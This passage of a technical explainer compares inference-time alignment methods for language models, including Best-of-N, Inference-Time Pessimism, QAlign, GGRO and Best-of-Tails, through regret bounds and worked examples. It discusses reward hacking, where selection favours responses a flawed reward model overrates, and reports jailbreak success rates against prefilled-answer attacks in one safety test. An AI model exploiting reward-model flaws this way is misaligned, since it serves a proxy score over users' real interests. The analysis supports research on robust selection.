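| 0.0032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.095 | 3,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 920 |
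| 0.1 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.03 | 70 |

The best beta is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. The bound is then proportional to √C·ε, the same quantity that limits every selection method. For Best-of-N, the lowest value of the bound was 0.19. The gap between Best-of-N and Inference-Time Pessimism widens with a better reward model. If the error drops to 0.001, the bound falls to 0.04 for Best-of-N and to just under 0.01 for Inference-Time Pessimism.

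Pessimistic rules need more draws. The number grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, compared with ε^(−2/3) for Best-of-N at its best N. Some of this extra sampling is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 1/ε draws, any method can lose about 1/N on some problem, even one with good coverage.

The actual loss of Inference-Time Pessimism, like that of Best-of-N, can be far below the bound. In the three-answer example, where one draw in 20,000 produces a wrong answer with a perfect score, Best-of-N returned that answer 99.3% of the time at 100,000 draws. Inference-Time Pessimism at a beta of 0.0032 approximates a policy that returns it 0.08% of the time, and more draws only bring the output closer to that policy.

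### A floor that doesn't sink

Huang and colleagues call their method scaling-monotonic because, for a fixed beta, once N is large enough for the guarantee to apply, the same guarantee applies at every larger N. Best-of-N does not have this property.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that more draws always improve the result, although the name could suggest this. Suppose the comparison policy answers 90% of questions correctly and the bound on regret is 0.1. The theorem then guarantees at least 80% accuracy. A method whose accuracy reaches 88% at 5,000 draws and falls to 83% at 50,000 still meets that guarantee. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, though accuracy in their experiments was close to monotonic. They saw a small dip at low values of beta, which they attribute to the fallback. When the program accepts nothing, it returns the Best-of-N choice, so for small N the method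 partly behaves like Best-of-N.

The floor also applies relative to the base model, which is one possible comparison policy and has a coverage coefficient of 1. At the best beta in the table, the bound on the loss relative to an ordinary draw from the base model is about 0.045, again ignoring constants. This bound is useful because Best-of-N can perform much worse than the base model.

The height of the floor depends on beta, and the best beta depends on ε and C. An operator doesn't know ε or C, because both depend on the true reward. Both also vary from prompt to prompt, so even a well-tuned beta is not the best for every prompt.

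If beta is off by a factor of two in either direction, the bound rises by 17%, but if it is off by a factor of ten, the bound nearly quadruples. An operator with an estimate of ε but not of C can set beta equal to ε. The bound then grows with C·ε instead of √C·ε, which in the example makes it 0.14 instead of 0.095. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* recommends the equivalent choice for training, and Huang and colleagues say there that it is unclear how to find the best value from data.

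Best-of-N has a similar problem with N, but Huang and colleagues argue that beta is easier to tune, because one can fix N at whatever the budget allows and then adjust only beta.

### Favouring responses that resemble the others

An earlier rule keeps the choice close to the base model by comparing the responses with each other. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the response with the highest value of

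r̂(y) + beta · (average similarity of y to the responses in the pool)

To measure the similarity of two texts, a separate model turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the rule compares the directions of the two lists. With beta at zero, the rule is Best-of-N. With a very large beta, it returns the most central response in the pool regardless of score, a method translation researchers call minimum Bayes risk decoding.

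Suppose most of the pool consists of similar answers that score 0.6 and have an average similarity of 0.8, while one unusual answer scores 0.9 and has an average similarity of 0.3. The rule returns the unusual answer if beta is below 0.6 and a typical one if it is above. Inference-Time Pessimism would give equal weights to two responses with equal scores, even if one of them were very unusual.

Jinnai and colleagues first considered a KL penalty on each response, but in most cases it did no better than Best-of-N. For a policy that always returns one response y, the KL divergence is log(1/q(y)), where q(y) is the reference model's probability of that response. Any exact wording has a tiny probability, so the divergence is large. It ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses to a single question about Broadway actors. KL divergence also does not account for the similarity between responses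 such as "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it". Average similarity avoids both problems. Jinnai and colleagues prove that it corresponds to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, in terms of meaning, one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another.

The rule beat Best-of-N in most settings in tests with up to 128 responses per prompt, where a stronger reward model stood in for the true reward. The best beta ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the dataset and reward model, so an operator needs some prompts to tune it, although about ten were enough in the paper's analysis.

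The rule has less theoretical support than Inference-Time Pessimism. Ichihara and colleagues, including Jinnai, call the original a heuristic. Their worst-case result covers a randomised version of it and doesn't directly apply to the rule that returns a single top response.

The rule also takes a lot of computation with large pools, because the program has to compare every response with every other. A pool of 128 has about 8,000 pairs, and a pool of 8,192 has more than 33 million. Jinnai and colleagues expect faster approximations from translation research to reduce the computation to an amount proportional to the pool size.

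## How does the restraint keep a method from selecting its best candidates?

Inference-Time Pessimism limits how often it returns a rare, high-scoring response, and the limit is equally strict whether the response is excellent or overrated. This can be a drawback in the earlier example, where one base-model answer in a thousand scores 1 and the rest score 0.5, if the program can draw enough answers for a high-scoring one to turn up.

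The typical answers are worth their scores of 0.5. The outlier may be worth its score of 1, or it may be worth nothing.

| Rule | How often it returns the outlier | Average true reward if the outlier is worth 1 | Average true reward if it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 1,000 draws | 63% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Best-of-N, 4,000 draws | 98% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Soft Best-of-N, beta 0.1, ample draws | 13% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
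| Inference-Time Pessimism, beta 0.1, ample draws | 0.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inference-Time Pessimism, beta 0.001, ample draws | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Best-of-N returns the outlier whenever the pool contains it, so its percentages are the chances of drawing the outlier. Inference-Time Pessimism at a beta of 0.1 almost never returns it. Compared with Best-of-N at 4,000 draws, this loses nearly half a point of true reward if the outlier is as good as its score, and saves nearly half a point if the outlier is worthless. Either way, the user gets about the same true reward as from a single draw from the base model.

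### A cap that more draws cannot lift

However many responses the program draws, the rule can multiply a response's probability by at most the weight of one with the maximum reward, R:

(R − λ(x)) / beta

More draws give a better estimate of the threshold λ(x), but they can't push the threshold down indefinitely. The weights average 1, and replacing negative values with zero can only raise that average, so (average score − λ(x))/beta is at most 1. The threshold is therefore at least the average score minus beta, and the cap is at most

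1 + (R − average score) / beta

In the example, the average score is 0.5005. At a beta of 0.1, the cap is about 6, and the outlier's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. At a beta of 0.001, the cap is about 500, and the probability rises to 50%. Beta must be 0.0005 or less for the rule to always return the outlier.

The cap also depends on how well the base model already scores. If the typical answers scored 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cap at a beta of 0.1 would be about 2. The rule then can't favour the best answer as strongly, although favouring it would also improve the score less.

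Sriraman and Block propose another rule with a cap. It returns a random response from the top 1/M by score, which raises any response's probability by at most a factor of M, however many responses the program draws. With M at 6, this rule would also return the outlier 0.6% of the time, and with M at 1,000 it would always return the outlier. The operator sets this cap directly, whereas the cap under Inference-Time Pessimism depends on beta and the scores, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

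### Why the results level off early

At a beta of 0.1, the accept-or-reject step accepts a typical answer about 17% of the time and always accepts the outlier. But the program stops at the first answer it accepts, which takes six tries on average, and six tries include the outlier about 0.6% of the time. The rest of a pool of 4,000 draws only helps to estimate the threshold, so the program is no more likely to return this outlier than Best-of-N with six draws.

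Huang and colleagues saw this levelling-off in their experiments on grade-school maths problems. As N grew, the average score of Best-of-N's responses kept rising, while the average under Inference-Time Pessimism stopped rising at a level that depended on beta. When they allowed up to 8,192 draws per problem and raised beta, the program accepted a response after fewer tries and the average score fell. Accuracy rose, however, because they used their smallest reward model, whose highest scores were often misleading. A ceiling on the score does harm only if higher-scoring responses would have been better.

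The same levelling-off occurs when scores vary smoothly, with no single outlier. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, the limits of the scale are too far out to matter much, and beta is a tenth of the standard deviation. The average score of the returned response then levels off at 1.8 standard deviations above the base model's average, which Best-of-N reaches with about 19 draws. If beta is a hundredth of the standard deviation, the average levels off at 2.6 standard deviations above, which Best-of-N reaches with about 140 draws.

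Best-of-N has no such ceiling on a bell curve. Yu and colleagues work out the most that any selection rule could achieve when the true rewards follow a bell curve. The best of N draws is on average slightly less than √(2 · log N) standard deviations above the mean, so it keeps rising with N, but more and more slowly. With 4,000 draws, the average is about 3.6 standard deviations. If the scores are accurate, the whole difference between 1.8 and 3.6 is lost true reward.

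### Linear and exponential weights

At a beta of 0.1, Inference-Time Pessimism gives the outlier 6 times the weight of a typical answer, while Soft Best-of-N gives it 148 times. Based on differences like this, Hsu and colleagues argue that linear weights are too conservative when high scores are rare.

Comparing the two rules at the same beta exaggerates the difference, because beta has a different effect in each. Inference-Time Pessimism also returns the outlier 13% of the time if beta is about 0.004. But linear weights also do more to favour responses that score well without being the best. Suppose one answer in a hundred scores 0.9, while the outlier still scores 1 and the rest 0.5. At a beta of 0.001, these runners-up raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.82 and lower the cap from 500 to about 180. The rule now returns the outlier only 18% of the time and a runner-up the other 82%. It misses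 the best candidate more often than before, but the average score rises from 0.75 to 0.92 because the runners-up are nearly as good. Soft Best-of-N at a beta of 0.02 would return the outlier 94% of the time from the same answers.

Hsu and colleagues also conclude that Inference-Time Pessimism stays restrained however small beta is, but this is true of the formula they analyse, not of the actual rule. Their formula weights each response by 1 + r̂(y)/beta and rescales the weights to sum to 1, without subtracting a threshold. A typical response with a score of 0.5 therefore always has at least half the weight of the outlier, so the formula returns the outlier at most 0.2% of the time, even at a tiny beta. The actual rule returns it 50% of the time at a beta of 0.001. They introduce the rule they tested with a similar formula that also has no threshold, so the missing threshold may explain part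 of the early levelling-off in their experiments.

A more general weakness of linear weights is that they depend on the size of the gaps between scores. If the outlier scored 0.6 instead of 1, Best-of-N would return it as often as before, but Inference-Time Pessimism at a beta of 0.1 would return it only 0.2% of the time. This dependence makes sense if a small gap in score means a small gap in quality, but less sense if only the ranking of the scores is meaningful, as when one judges a method by its win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared policy's regret, measured by win rate, can be any number of times larger than that of their top-scores rule, even when both use their best settings.

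### Choosing at random

At a beta of 0.001, the outlier has a weight of 500 and each typical answer has a weight of 0.5. The rule chooses at random in proportion to these weights, and there are 999 typical answers for every outlier, so it still returns a typical answer half the time.

The weights never fall as the score rises, so always returning the response with the largest weight would amount to returning the one with the highest score, which is Best-of-N. The same applies to the weights in Soft Best-of-N. These rules are cautious because they choose at random, so an operator can't keep the protection without sometimes passing over the response with by far the largest weight.

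A rule can be both cautious and greedy if it adjusts the scores and then returns the response with the highest adjusted score. Jinnai and colleagues' rule adds a bonus for similarity to the other responses, and Yu and colleagues' method lowers individual scores. A small change in the adjustment can then decide whether the rule keeps all the benefit of an excellent outlier or loses all of it. If the adjustment reduces the outlier's lead over the typical answers by less than 0.5, the rule returns the outlier whenever the pool contains it, which is 98% of the time with 4,000 draws. If the reduction is more than 0.5, the rule never returns it.

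### Treating all rare responses alike

Like any distance penalty, the chi-squared penalty does not depend on whether there is a particular reason to doubt a score. Suppose the outlier is really two answers that both score 1, and the base model gives each of them once in 2,000 draws. One is a careful solution of a kind that the reward model has learned to score accurately, and the other is nonsense that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The rule returns each answer 0.3% of the time at a beta of 0.1 and 25% of the time at a beta of 0.001. No value of beta makes the good answer more likely than the bad one. Yu and colleagues' penalties can differ between equally rare responses, so their method could in principle separate the two if its measure of doubt is higher for the nonsense.

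Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may be "overly conservative" where the scores are already too low. For one maths problem, they compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers under each of their four reward models. Under the largest, a correct answer scored highest. Best-of-N would therefore always solve this problem with enough draws, so limiting high scores can only do harm there.

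A stricter kind of pessimism can give all the candidates the same score. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a learner that has a set of possible reward functions that fit its training data, rather than a single reward model. The pessimistic learner gives each response the lowest reward that any of these functions assigns to it. In one example, the pool contains two answers, at least one of which is good. Some functions in the set accept only the first answer and others accept only the second, so both get a worst-case reward of 0. The learner then has no basis for choosing between them and can't reliably return a good one.

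### How small beta has to be

The example also shows where the beta·C term in the regret bound comes from. A policy that always returns the outlier has a coverage coefficient, C, of 1,000. Until the rule becomes fully greedy, it returns the outlier with a probability of roughly

(score advantage) / (beta · C)

The score advantage is 0.5. At a beta of 0.1, beta·C is 100, so the probability of returning the outlier is about 0.5/100, or 0.5%, close to the exact figure of 0.6%. To return the outlier every time, beta·C must be no larger than the score advantage. An answer ten times rarer therefore needs a beta ten times smaller.

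Whether such a small beta is reasonable depends on the reward model's root-mean-square error, ε. Suppose ε is 0.01. Even if all of the error falls on the outlier, its estimated reward can be too high by at most 0.01·√1,000, or about 0.32. The outlier's true reward is then at least 0.68, while typical answers have a reward of about 0.5. Returning the outlier is therefore the right choice, and a rule that seldom does so is more cautious than the reward model's error justifies.

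With the right beta, Inference-Time Pessimism makes that choice. The regret bound is smallest when beta is ε/√C, which here is about 0.0003, and at this value the rule always returns the outlier if it has enough draws. If the operator instead sets beta for prompts on which one base-model answer in ten is good, the same formula gives about 0.003, and the rule returns the outlier only 16% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the rule returns the outlier 0.6% of the time.

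But if ε is as large as 0.032, the outlier could be worthless. The formula then gives a beta of 0.001, and the rule returns the outlier half the time. This is a reasonable hedge, since the operator can't tell from the score or the average error whether the outlier is worth 1 or 0. No method can guarantee a good result here, because the limit on what any rule can achieve, √C·ε, is as large as the whole reward scale.

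A fixed beta therefore always makes the results level off, but the level may be about right or far too low. Huang and colleagues found that beta usually needed tuning, and tuning typically produces one value for a whole set of prompts, even though coverage varies between them. If the reward model is equally accurate on all the prompts, that value is most likely to be too strict where good responses are rarest, which is also where thousands of draws could otherwise help most.

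## What if the base model rarely produces good responses?

If the base model gives a good response with probability p, the chance that at least one turns up among N independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Draws (N) | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

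If the base model produces a good response with probability p, it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. That is 3,000 samples when p is 1 in 1,000, and 3 million when p is 1 in a million. If none of the sampled responses is good, Best-of-N and Inference-Time Pessimism both fail, and raising the cap on selection does not help.

Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites measurements by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the draws grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of draws. Each tenfold increase in draws therefore added about the same number of solved problems. Hanneke and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the base model gives a good response with some constant probability.

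### Rare answers are also hard to judge

Even unlimited sampling would leave a second problem. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any coverage coefficient C of at least 16, up to the largest that the base model allows, there is a case with coverage no worse than C in which the regret is at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. The number of draws does not appear in this bound.

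A small example shows why. Suppose the base model gives each of two unusual answers, A and B, once in a thousand draws. One of them is really worth 0.8 and every other answer is worth 0.5, but the reward model scores every answer 0.5. The reward model's average error, ε, is then less than 0.01, but its scores don't distinguish A from B, however often the program draws them. Any method must return at least one of them no more than half the time, and if that is the good one, the regret is at least 0.15. The formula gives a floor of about 0.075 for this case.

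The same ε allows larger errors on rarer answers. For a one-in-a-million answer, even an ε of 0.001 allows an error of a full point. An operator who draws millions of samples to find such an answer therefore also needs a far more accurate reward model to recognise it.

Getting close to the floor also takes more draws from the base model as C grows. With an ε of 0.01, Inference-Time Pessimism at its best beta needs about 3,300 draws when C is 10 and about 40,000 when C is 1,000, ignoring constants.

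The method in *Best-of-Majority* (Di et al., 2026) needs a number of draws proportional to C, up to logarithmic factors, and more draws do not make it perform worse. Di and colleagues also show that when a method may submit k answers instead of one, the main term in their regret bound falls to √(C · ε²/k), and they prove a matching lower bound. In the example with A and B, submitting both answers removes the loss, provided that someone can then tell which one is good.

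### What a different set of draws can improve

Huang and colleagues' lower bound applies to methods that sample from a fixed base model. A method can also change the distribution it samples from, for instance by changing the prompt.

Suppose such a change makes good answers ten times as common and no other response more than ten times as common. The program then needs about a tenth as many draws, and C falls tenfold. But ε is an average over the responses the model produces, so the operator has to measure it again. If overrated answers have also become ten times as common, ε² can rise tenfold, which leaves C · ε² unchanged. The change still saves draws, but it makes the final choice more reliable only if it favours good answers over overrated ones, which is doubtful when the same reward model steers the change.

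### Examples in the prompt

*Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) retrieves high-reward examples related to the user's query and has the base model rewrite them in the format and style of the task. It then adds the rewritten examples to the prompt, draws N new responses and selects among them.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on maths problems and on safety, with several base models. It did better than selection without the examples at the same N, and needed a smaller N to reach the same performance. Its accuracy was 88.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 54.4% on the harder MATH-500. Accuracy measures true reward, so it would be low if the reward model chose badly overall. But it doesn't show whether the reward model makes more errors on the new responses than on the old ones.

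Examples and extra draws can reinforce each other. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports that combining them helped video-generation models by more than the sum of their separate benefits, on an artificial task that was not in the training data. The formula for p gives one reason to expect this when good answers are rare. Raising p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success with a single draw, but 54 points with a hundred draws.

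The examples can also be the model's own earlier responses. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) generate responses one after another and add a response to the prompt only if it scores high enough. They prove that ordinary Best-of-N is suboptimal when the base model is a mixture of several policies. Their slides, *Sequential Reward Filtering* (2026), give an example with three draws. The first scores 0.42 and is not added to the prompt. The second scores 0.82 and is added, and the third, generated with the second in the prompt, scores 0.87.

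A threshold on the score keeps out weak responses but lets in overrated ones. Under Best-of-N, an overrated response doesn't affect the other draws, but here it becomes an example for all the later ones. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this worry. It proves that a language model's attention mechanism can, with suitable parameters, combine earlier outputs and their scores in the prompt much as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm would. If real models behave this way, misleading scores in the prompt would have an effect similar to misleading rewards in training.

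### Steering the model while it writes

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, intervene during generation. Their method, GGRO, works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time:

1. At each position, the program computes the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely.
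2. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program inserts a "nudging token". It uses the gradient of the reward model's score, which estimates how much each possible token would change the score, and picks the most promising one.
3. The base model continues from there until it reaches the next uncertain position.
4. The program produces several versions of this segment, scores them, and keeps the best.

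A threshold of 1.5 corresponds roughly to an even choice among four or five tokens. At this threshold, the program inserted about one token in ten on a set of harmful requests. Lower thresholds led to more insertions but hardly any improvement.

Lin and Zhang tested two Llama models, the larger with a strong reward model and the smaller with a weaker one. In the safety test, the attacker wrote the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

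| Test | Single draw | Best-of-N, 64 draws | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, 8B model | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests, 8B model | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, 8B model | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Successful attacks, 3B model | 67.8% | 65.9% | 59.4% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, 3B model | 39.5% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

The gains over Best-of-N are large against attacks and small on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and let the base model write every segment unaided, the 8B model's attack rate rose from 26% to 38%, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%.

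The attack results are consistent with GGRO helping where good responses are rare, but they don't prove it. A single draw from the 8B model resists the attack 46% of the time. If that were the chance on every prompt, 64 draws would almost always include a safe response, yet Best-of-N still failed on about a third of the prompts. Either sampling fails because safe responses are very rare on those prompts, or the pool includes safe responses but the reward model scores harmful ones higher.

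Lin and Zhang also compared the candidate segments directly on 50 prompts and found that GGRO's scored higher than the base model's. They conclude that GGRO covers more high-quality responses. But the scores came from the same reward model whose gradient GGRO had used to pick the tokens, so we would expect higher scores whether or not the segments were better.

Their test of reward hacking is more informative, because it measures accuracy as well as score. They gave both methods increasing computing time on MMLU-Pro. Best-of-N's accuracy peaked and then fell while its score kept rising, whereas GGRO's accuracy rose throughout and its score levelled off. Lin and Zhang attribute this to GGRO comparing fewer than ten candidates at a time, so that extreme scores, where errors dominate, seldom arise.

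This explanation is incomplete because GGRO chooses among up to eight versions of every segment. Each choice can add up to 1.2 to the KL divergence from the base model, so 20 choices can add up to 24, before counting the inserted tokens. Best-of-N with 48 draws, the most in this test, can reach only 2.9. GGRO may therefore move much further from the base model than Best-of-N does. GGRO resisted reward hacking with one reward model and at most eight versions per segment, but the small number of candidates doesn't guarantee that it will continue to do so.

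Compared with Best-of-N, GGRO took less than a third of the time on MMLU-Pro but somewhat more time on short conversational answers. It requires the base model's token probabilities and the reward model's gradients, which a commercial interface may not provide.

### Rewriting the end of a response

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, need only a model that can continue a given beginning. Their method, QAlign, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques that reach a target distribution through a series of small random changes. It starts with an ordinary draw from the base model and then repeats three steps. The program picks a random position in the current response, has the base model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

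min( 1, exp( (new score − old score)/beta ) · (old length/new length) )

If the program rejects the new version, it keeps the old one. With a beta of 1 and equal lengths, it always accepts a version that scores higher, and accepts one that scores a point lower 37% of the time.

A chain that repeatedly rewrites part of its last response can reach answers that independent draws would seldom produce. Suppose a solution takes three steps and the base model gets each right one time in ten. An independent draw gets all three right once in a thousand. Once the chain has a response with the first two steps right, rewriting from that point succeeds one time in ten. This advantage depends on the reward model scoring partly correct responses higher, since otherwise the chain is no more likely to keep them than other responses. Faria and Smith note that the search can only move so fast, because each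 new version shares its beginning with the last.

After many steps, QAlign's chain samples from the same KL-penalised distribution that Soft Best-of-N approaches. More computation brings QAlign closer to this fixed target. Best-of-N has no such target, and Faria and Smith show that when scores follow a bell curve, it behaves roughly like the same formula with a beta that shrinks as N grows.

QAlign also returns the most common final answer in the chain or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others, rather than the response with the top score. With 1,024 responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter model and a general-purpose reward model, the average accuracy on five test sets was as follows.

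| Method | Draws | Final choice | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Independent | Top score | 53.5% |
| Majority vote | Independent | Most common answer | 62.3% |
| Weighted majority vote | Independent | Most common answer, weighted by exp(score/beta) | 59.2% |
| QAlign | Chain | Most common answer | 67.1% |

Most of QAlign's lead over Best-of-N may not come from better samples. A majority vote doesn't use the reward model, yet it beats Best-of-N by almost nine points with the same kind of samples. The weighted vote is the closest comparison because it has the same target as QAlign and differs mainly in drawing its samples independently. QAlign leads it by eight points overall, but by only about three on the four test sets with definite answers. The rest of the lead comes from an instruction-following test on which the weighted vote did unusually badly.

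Faria and Smith tested what happens when the reward model becomes less reliable. They trained one for maths problems and used it on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, a variant by other researchers that changes the numbers and adds redundant clauses. The changes hurt Best-of-N and the weighted vote more than the plain majority vote. Given enough computation, QAlign matched the majority vote, so the unreliable scores did it no lasting harm but gave it no advantage. On the original problems, Best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a while, before its own error rate began to rise.

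The fixed target and the vote protect against an occasional overrated response, but they also make a rare correct answer less likely to be selected. With the beta of 0.5 that Faria and Smith used for the general-purpose reward model, a one-in-a-thousand answer must outscore the others by about 3.5 points to make up half of the target distribution, and a one-in-a-million answer must outscore them by about 7. An equally rare overrated answer with the same lead would make up the same share.

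### Training the model for later selection

An operator who can retrain the base model can also train it specifically for use under Best-of-N, as in *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025). This method replaces each response's score with the share of the original model's responses that it beats, transforms that number to suit the selection rule, and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It raised the win rate after selection by up to 3–8% compared with other training methods, according to a judge separate from the reward model. Replacing scores with rankings also reduced reward hacking. But training for Best-of-N puts more weight on the top of the ranking. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a weight of N · u^(N−1) for a response at quantile u, the same formula that describes which responses Best-of-N selects. With an N of 64, middling responses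 have almost no influence on training, so any overrated responses at the very top have a large influence.

### When the method can check its answers

All these methods rely on a reward model that may be wrong. Huang and colleagues leave open the case where a method can query a true verifier, such as a proof checker, while it searches. Exploration is then safe, much as it is for an online learner, because a bad response uses one check and never reaches the user.

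In the earlier three-answer example, Best-of-N with 100,000 draws almost always returned the overrated answer. Those draws include about five copies of it, with thousands of correct answers ranked just below. A verifier that checked the candidates from the top down would reject those copies and accept the next answer. It can't supply an answer that the base model never gave, so a one-in-a-million answer would still take about 3 million independent draws. But a verifier would make methods that change the draws much less risky, since they could use the reward model to guide sampling without relying on it to choose the final answer.

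## When does optimism pay, and when does pessimism?

Without a verifier, an operator has to decide how far to trust high scores before knowing whether they are accurate. Hsu and colleagues propose deciding this separately for each prompt, based on how the scores in the pool are distributed near the maximum. Based on their theory, they recommend optimism when few responses score close to the maximum and pessimism when many do.

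### Gain and distortion

The theory starts from a bound on regret. With enough draws, the selection rule affects only two of its terms:

regret ≤ (terms the rule cannot change) + distortion − gain

The gain is the average score of the responses the rule returns, minus the average score of the base model's responses. At most √C_p · ε of this gain can be due to scoring errors, where C_p is the rule's own coverage coefficient and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. This limit is called the distortion. Favouring high scores more strongly raises both the gain and the distortion, so it is worthwhile only while the gain grows faster.

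To find out how this balance depends on the scores, Hsu and colleagues put them on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the share of responses within a distance u of the maximum is

u^(1/κ)

The number κ is their tail index for the scores.

| κ | Share of responses scoring above 0.9 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.67 |
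| 10 | 79% | 0.91 |

They call a large κ a heavy tail and a small κ a light one. Statisticians normally call a tail heavy when values far above the rest turn up unusually often, but here the scale has a fixed top, and "heavy" means that many responses score near it. A prompt on which almost every answer scores above 0.9 is heavy-tailed in this sense, even though no answer scores far above the rest.

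The theory compares an optimistic rule, Soft Best-of-N, with linear weights, which represent Inference-Time Pessimism. When κ is large, pessimism looks safer because the distortion of Soft Best-of-N appears to grow in proportion to 1/beta² as beta shrinks, while that of the linear weights stays bounded. When κ is small, both rules have little distortion, and Soft Best-of-N has the larger gain because its exponential weights give more weight to rare high scores.

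### Best-of-Tails step by step

The method built on this theory, Best-of-Tails, moves between the two kinds of weights. For each prompt, the program does the following:

1. It draws N responses, scores them and divides the scores by the maximum possible score.
2. It estimates κ from the top K scores, where K is about √N. For each of them, it takes the distance from 1 of the next score down, the (K+1)th, and divides it by that response's own distance from 1. The average of the logarithms of these ratios is the Hill estimate, a standard tool for measuring tails.
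3. It computes α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), which lies between 1 and 2. The pivot, κ₀, is the median estimate over a set of prompts.
4. It gives each response the weight (1 + (α − 1) · r̂(y)/beta)^(1/(α − 1)).
5. It picks one response at random in proportion to the weights.

The weights come from a penalty called the Tsallis divergence. As α approaches 1, the penalty becomes the KL divergence and the weights approach exp(r̂(y)/beta). At α = 2, the penalty is the chi-squared divergence and the weights equal 1 + r̂(y)/beta.

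Suppose a pool has 16 responses, so K is 4, and the top five scores are 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Their distances from 1 are 0.40, 0.45, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50. The estimate is

κ = ( log(0.50/0.40) + log(0.50/0.45) + log(0.50/0.48) + log(0.50/0.49) ) / 4 ≈ 0.10

With a pivot of 0.1, α is about 1.5. If the top five scores were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 instead, the estimate would be 0.81 and α would be 1.89.

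An α of 1.5 is halfway along the scale, but its weights are much closer to those at the pessimistic end. The next table shows how much more weight a response with a score of 0.9 gets than one with a score of 0.5 when β is 0.1.

| α | Weight at 0.9 divided by weight at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 (exponential weights) | 55 |
| 1.01 | 42 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 (linear weights) | 1.7 |

A prompt gets an α of 1.1 only if its κ is a ninth of the pivot. The pivot is the median, so half of the prompts get an α of at least 1.5 however reliable the reward model is. Best-of-Tails can detect that one prompt's scores are more crowded at the top than another's, but not that the reward model is more reliable on all prompts.

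The weights in Hsu and colleagues' algorithm also lack a threshold. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the exact solution for the Rényi divergence, which ranks policies by distance in the same order as the Tsallis divergence. The optimal weight is proportional to (r̂(y) − threshold)^(1/(α − 1)), and responses below the threshold get no weight. In their proof, Hsu and colleagues mention that this shift is necessary, but their algorithm only rescales the weights. At an α of 1.5, a response that scores 0.9 therefore gets at most 3.24 times the weight of one that scores 0.5, however small beta is.

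The estimate of κ is noisy as well. Its standard error is about κ/√K, which is 38% of κ with 50 draws and 18% with 1,024. A single response can also change it a lot. In a pool of 1,000 where 999 responses score 0.5, the estimate is 0.05 if the remaining one scores 0.9 and 0.20 if it scores 0.999. If it scores exactly 1, the formula divides by zero.

### Testing the argument

Hsu and colleagues compare upper bounds on the loss of each rule. A rule with a smaller upper bound has a better guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily lose less. They also compare the rules at the same beta, although beta affects each rule differently, as the earlier example with the outlier showed.

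In the light-tailed case, the two gains are almost the same. Both are approximately κ²/beta, and they differ only by a term of order κ³/beta², which is much smaller when κ is well below beta. With κ = 0.05 and beta = 0.5, the exact gains are 0.0045 for Soft Best-of-N and 0.0038 for the linear weights, a difference of less than a thousandth of the scale. Soft Best-of-N's lead can be much larger when beta is small, but the approximation no longer applies there.

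The derivation for the heavy-tailed case has a more serious problem. It estimates the distortion of Soft Best-of-N by expanding the exponential weights as a series and dropping everything after the squared term, but the dropped terms are not small when beta is small. The table below compares this approximation with exact values for κ = 10 and beta = 0.1, with distortion as a multiple of ε.

| Rule | Distortion, approximate | Distortion, exact | Gain, exact |
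|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Best-of-N | 3.5 | 1.11 | 0.081 |
| Linear weights, no threshold | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.039 |
| Inference-Time Pessimism, with its threshold | – | 1.13 | 0.085 |

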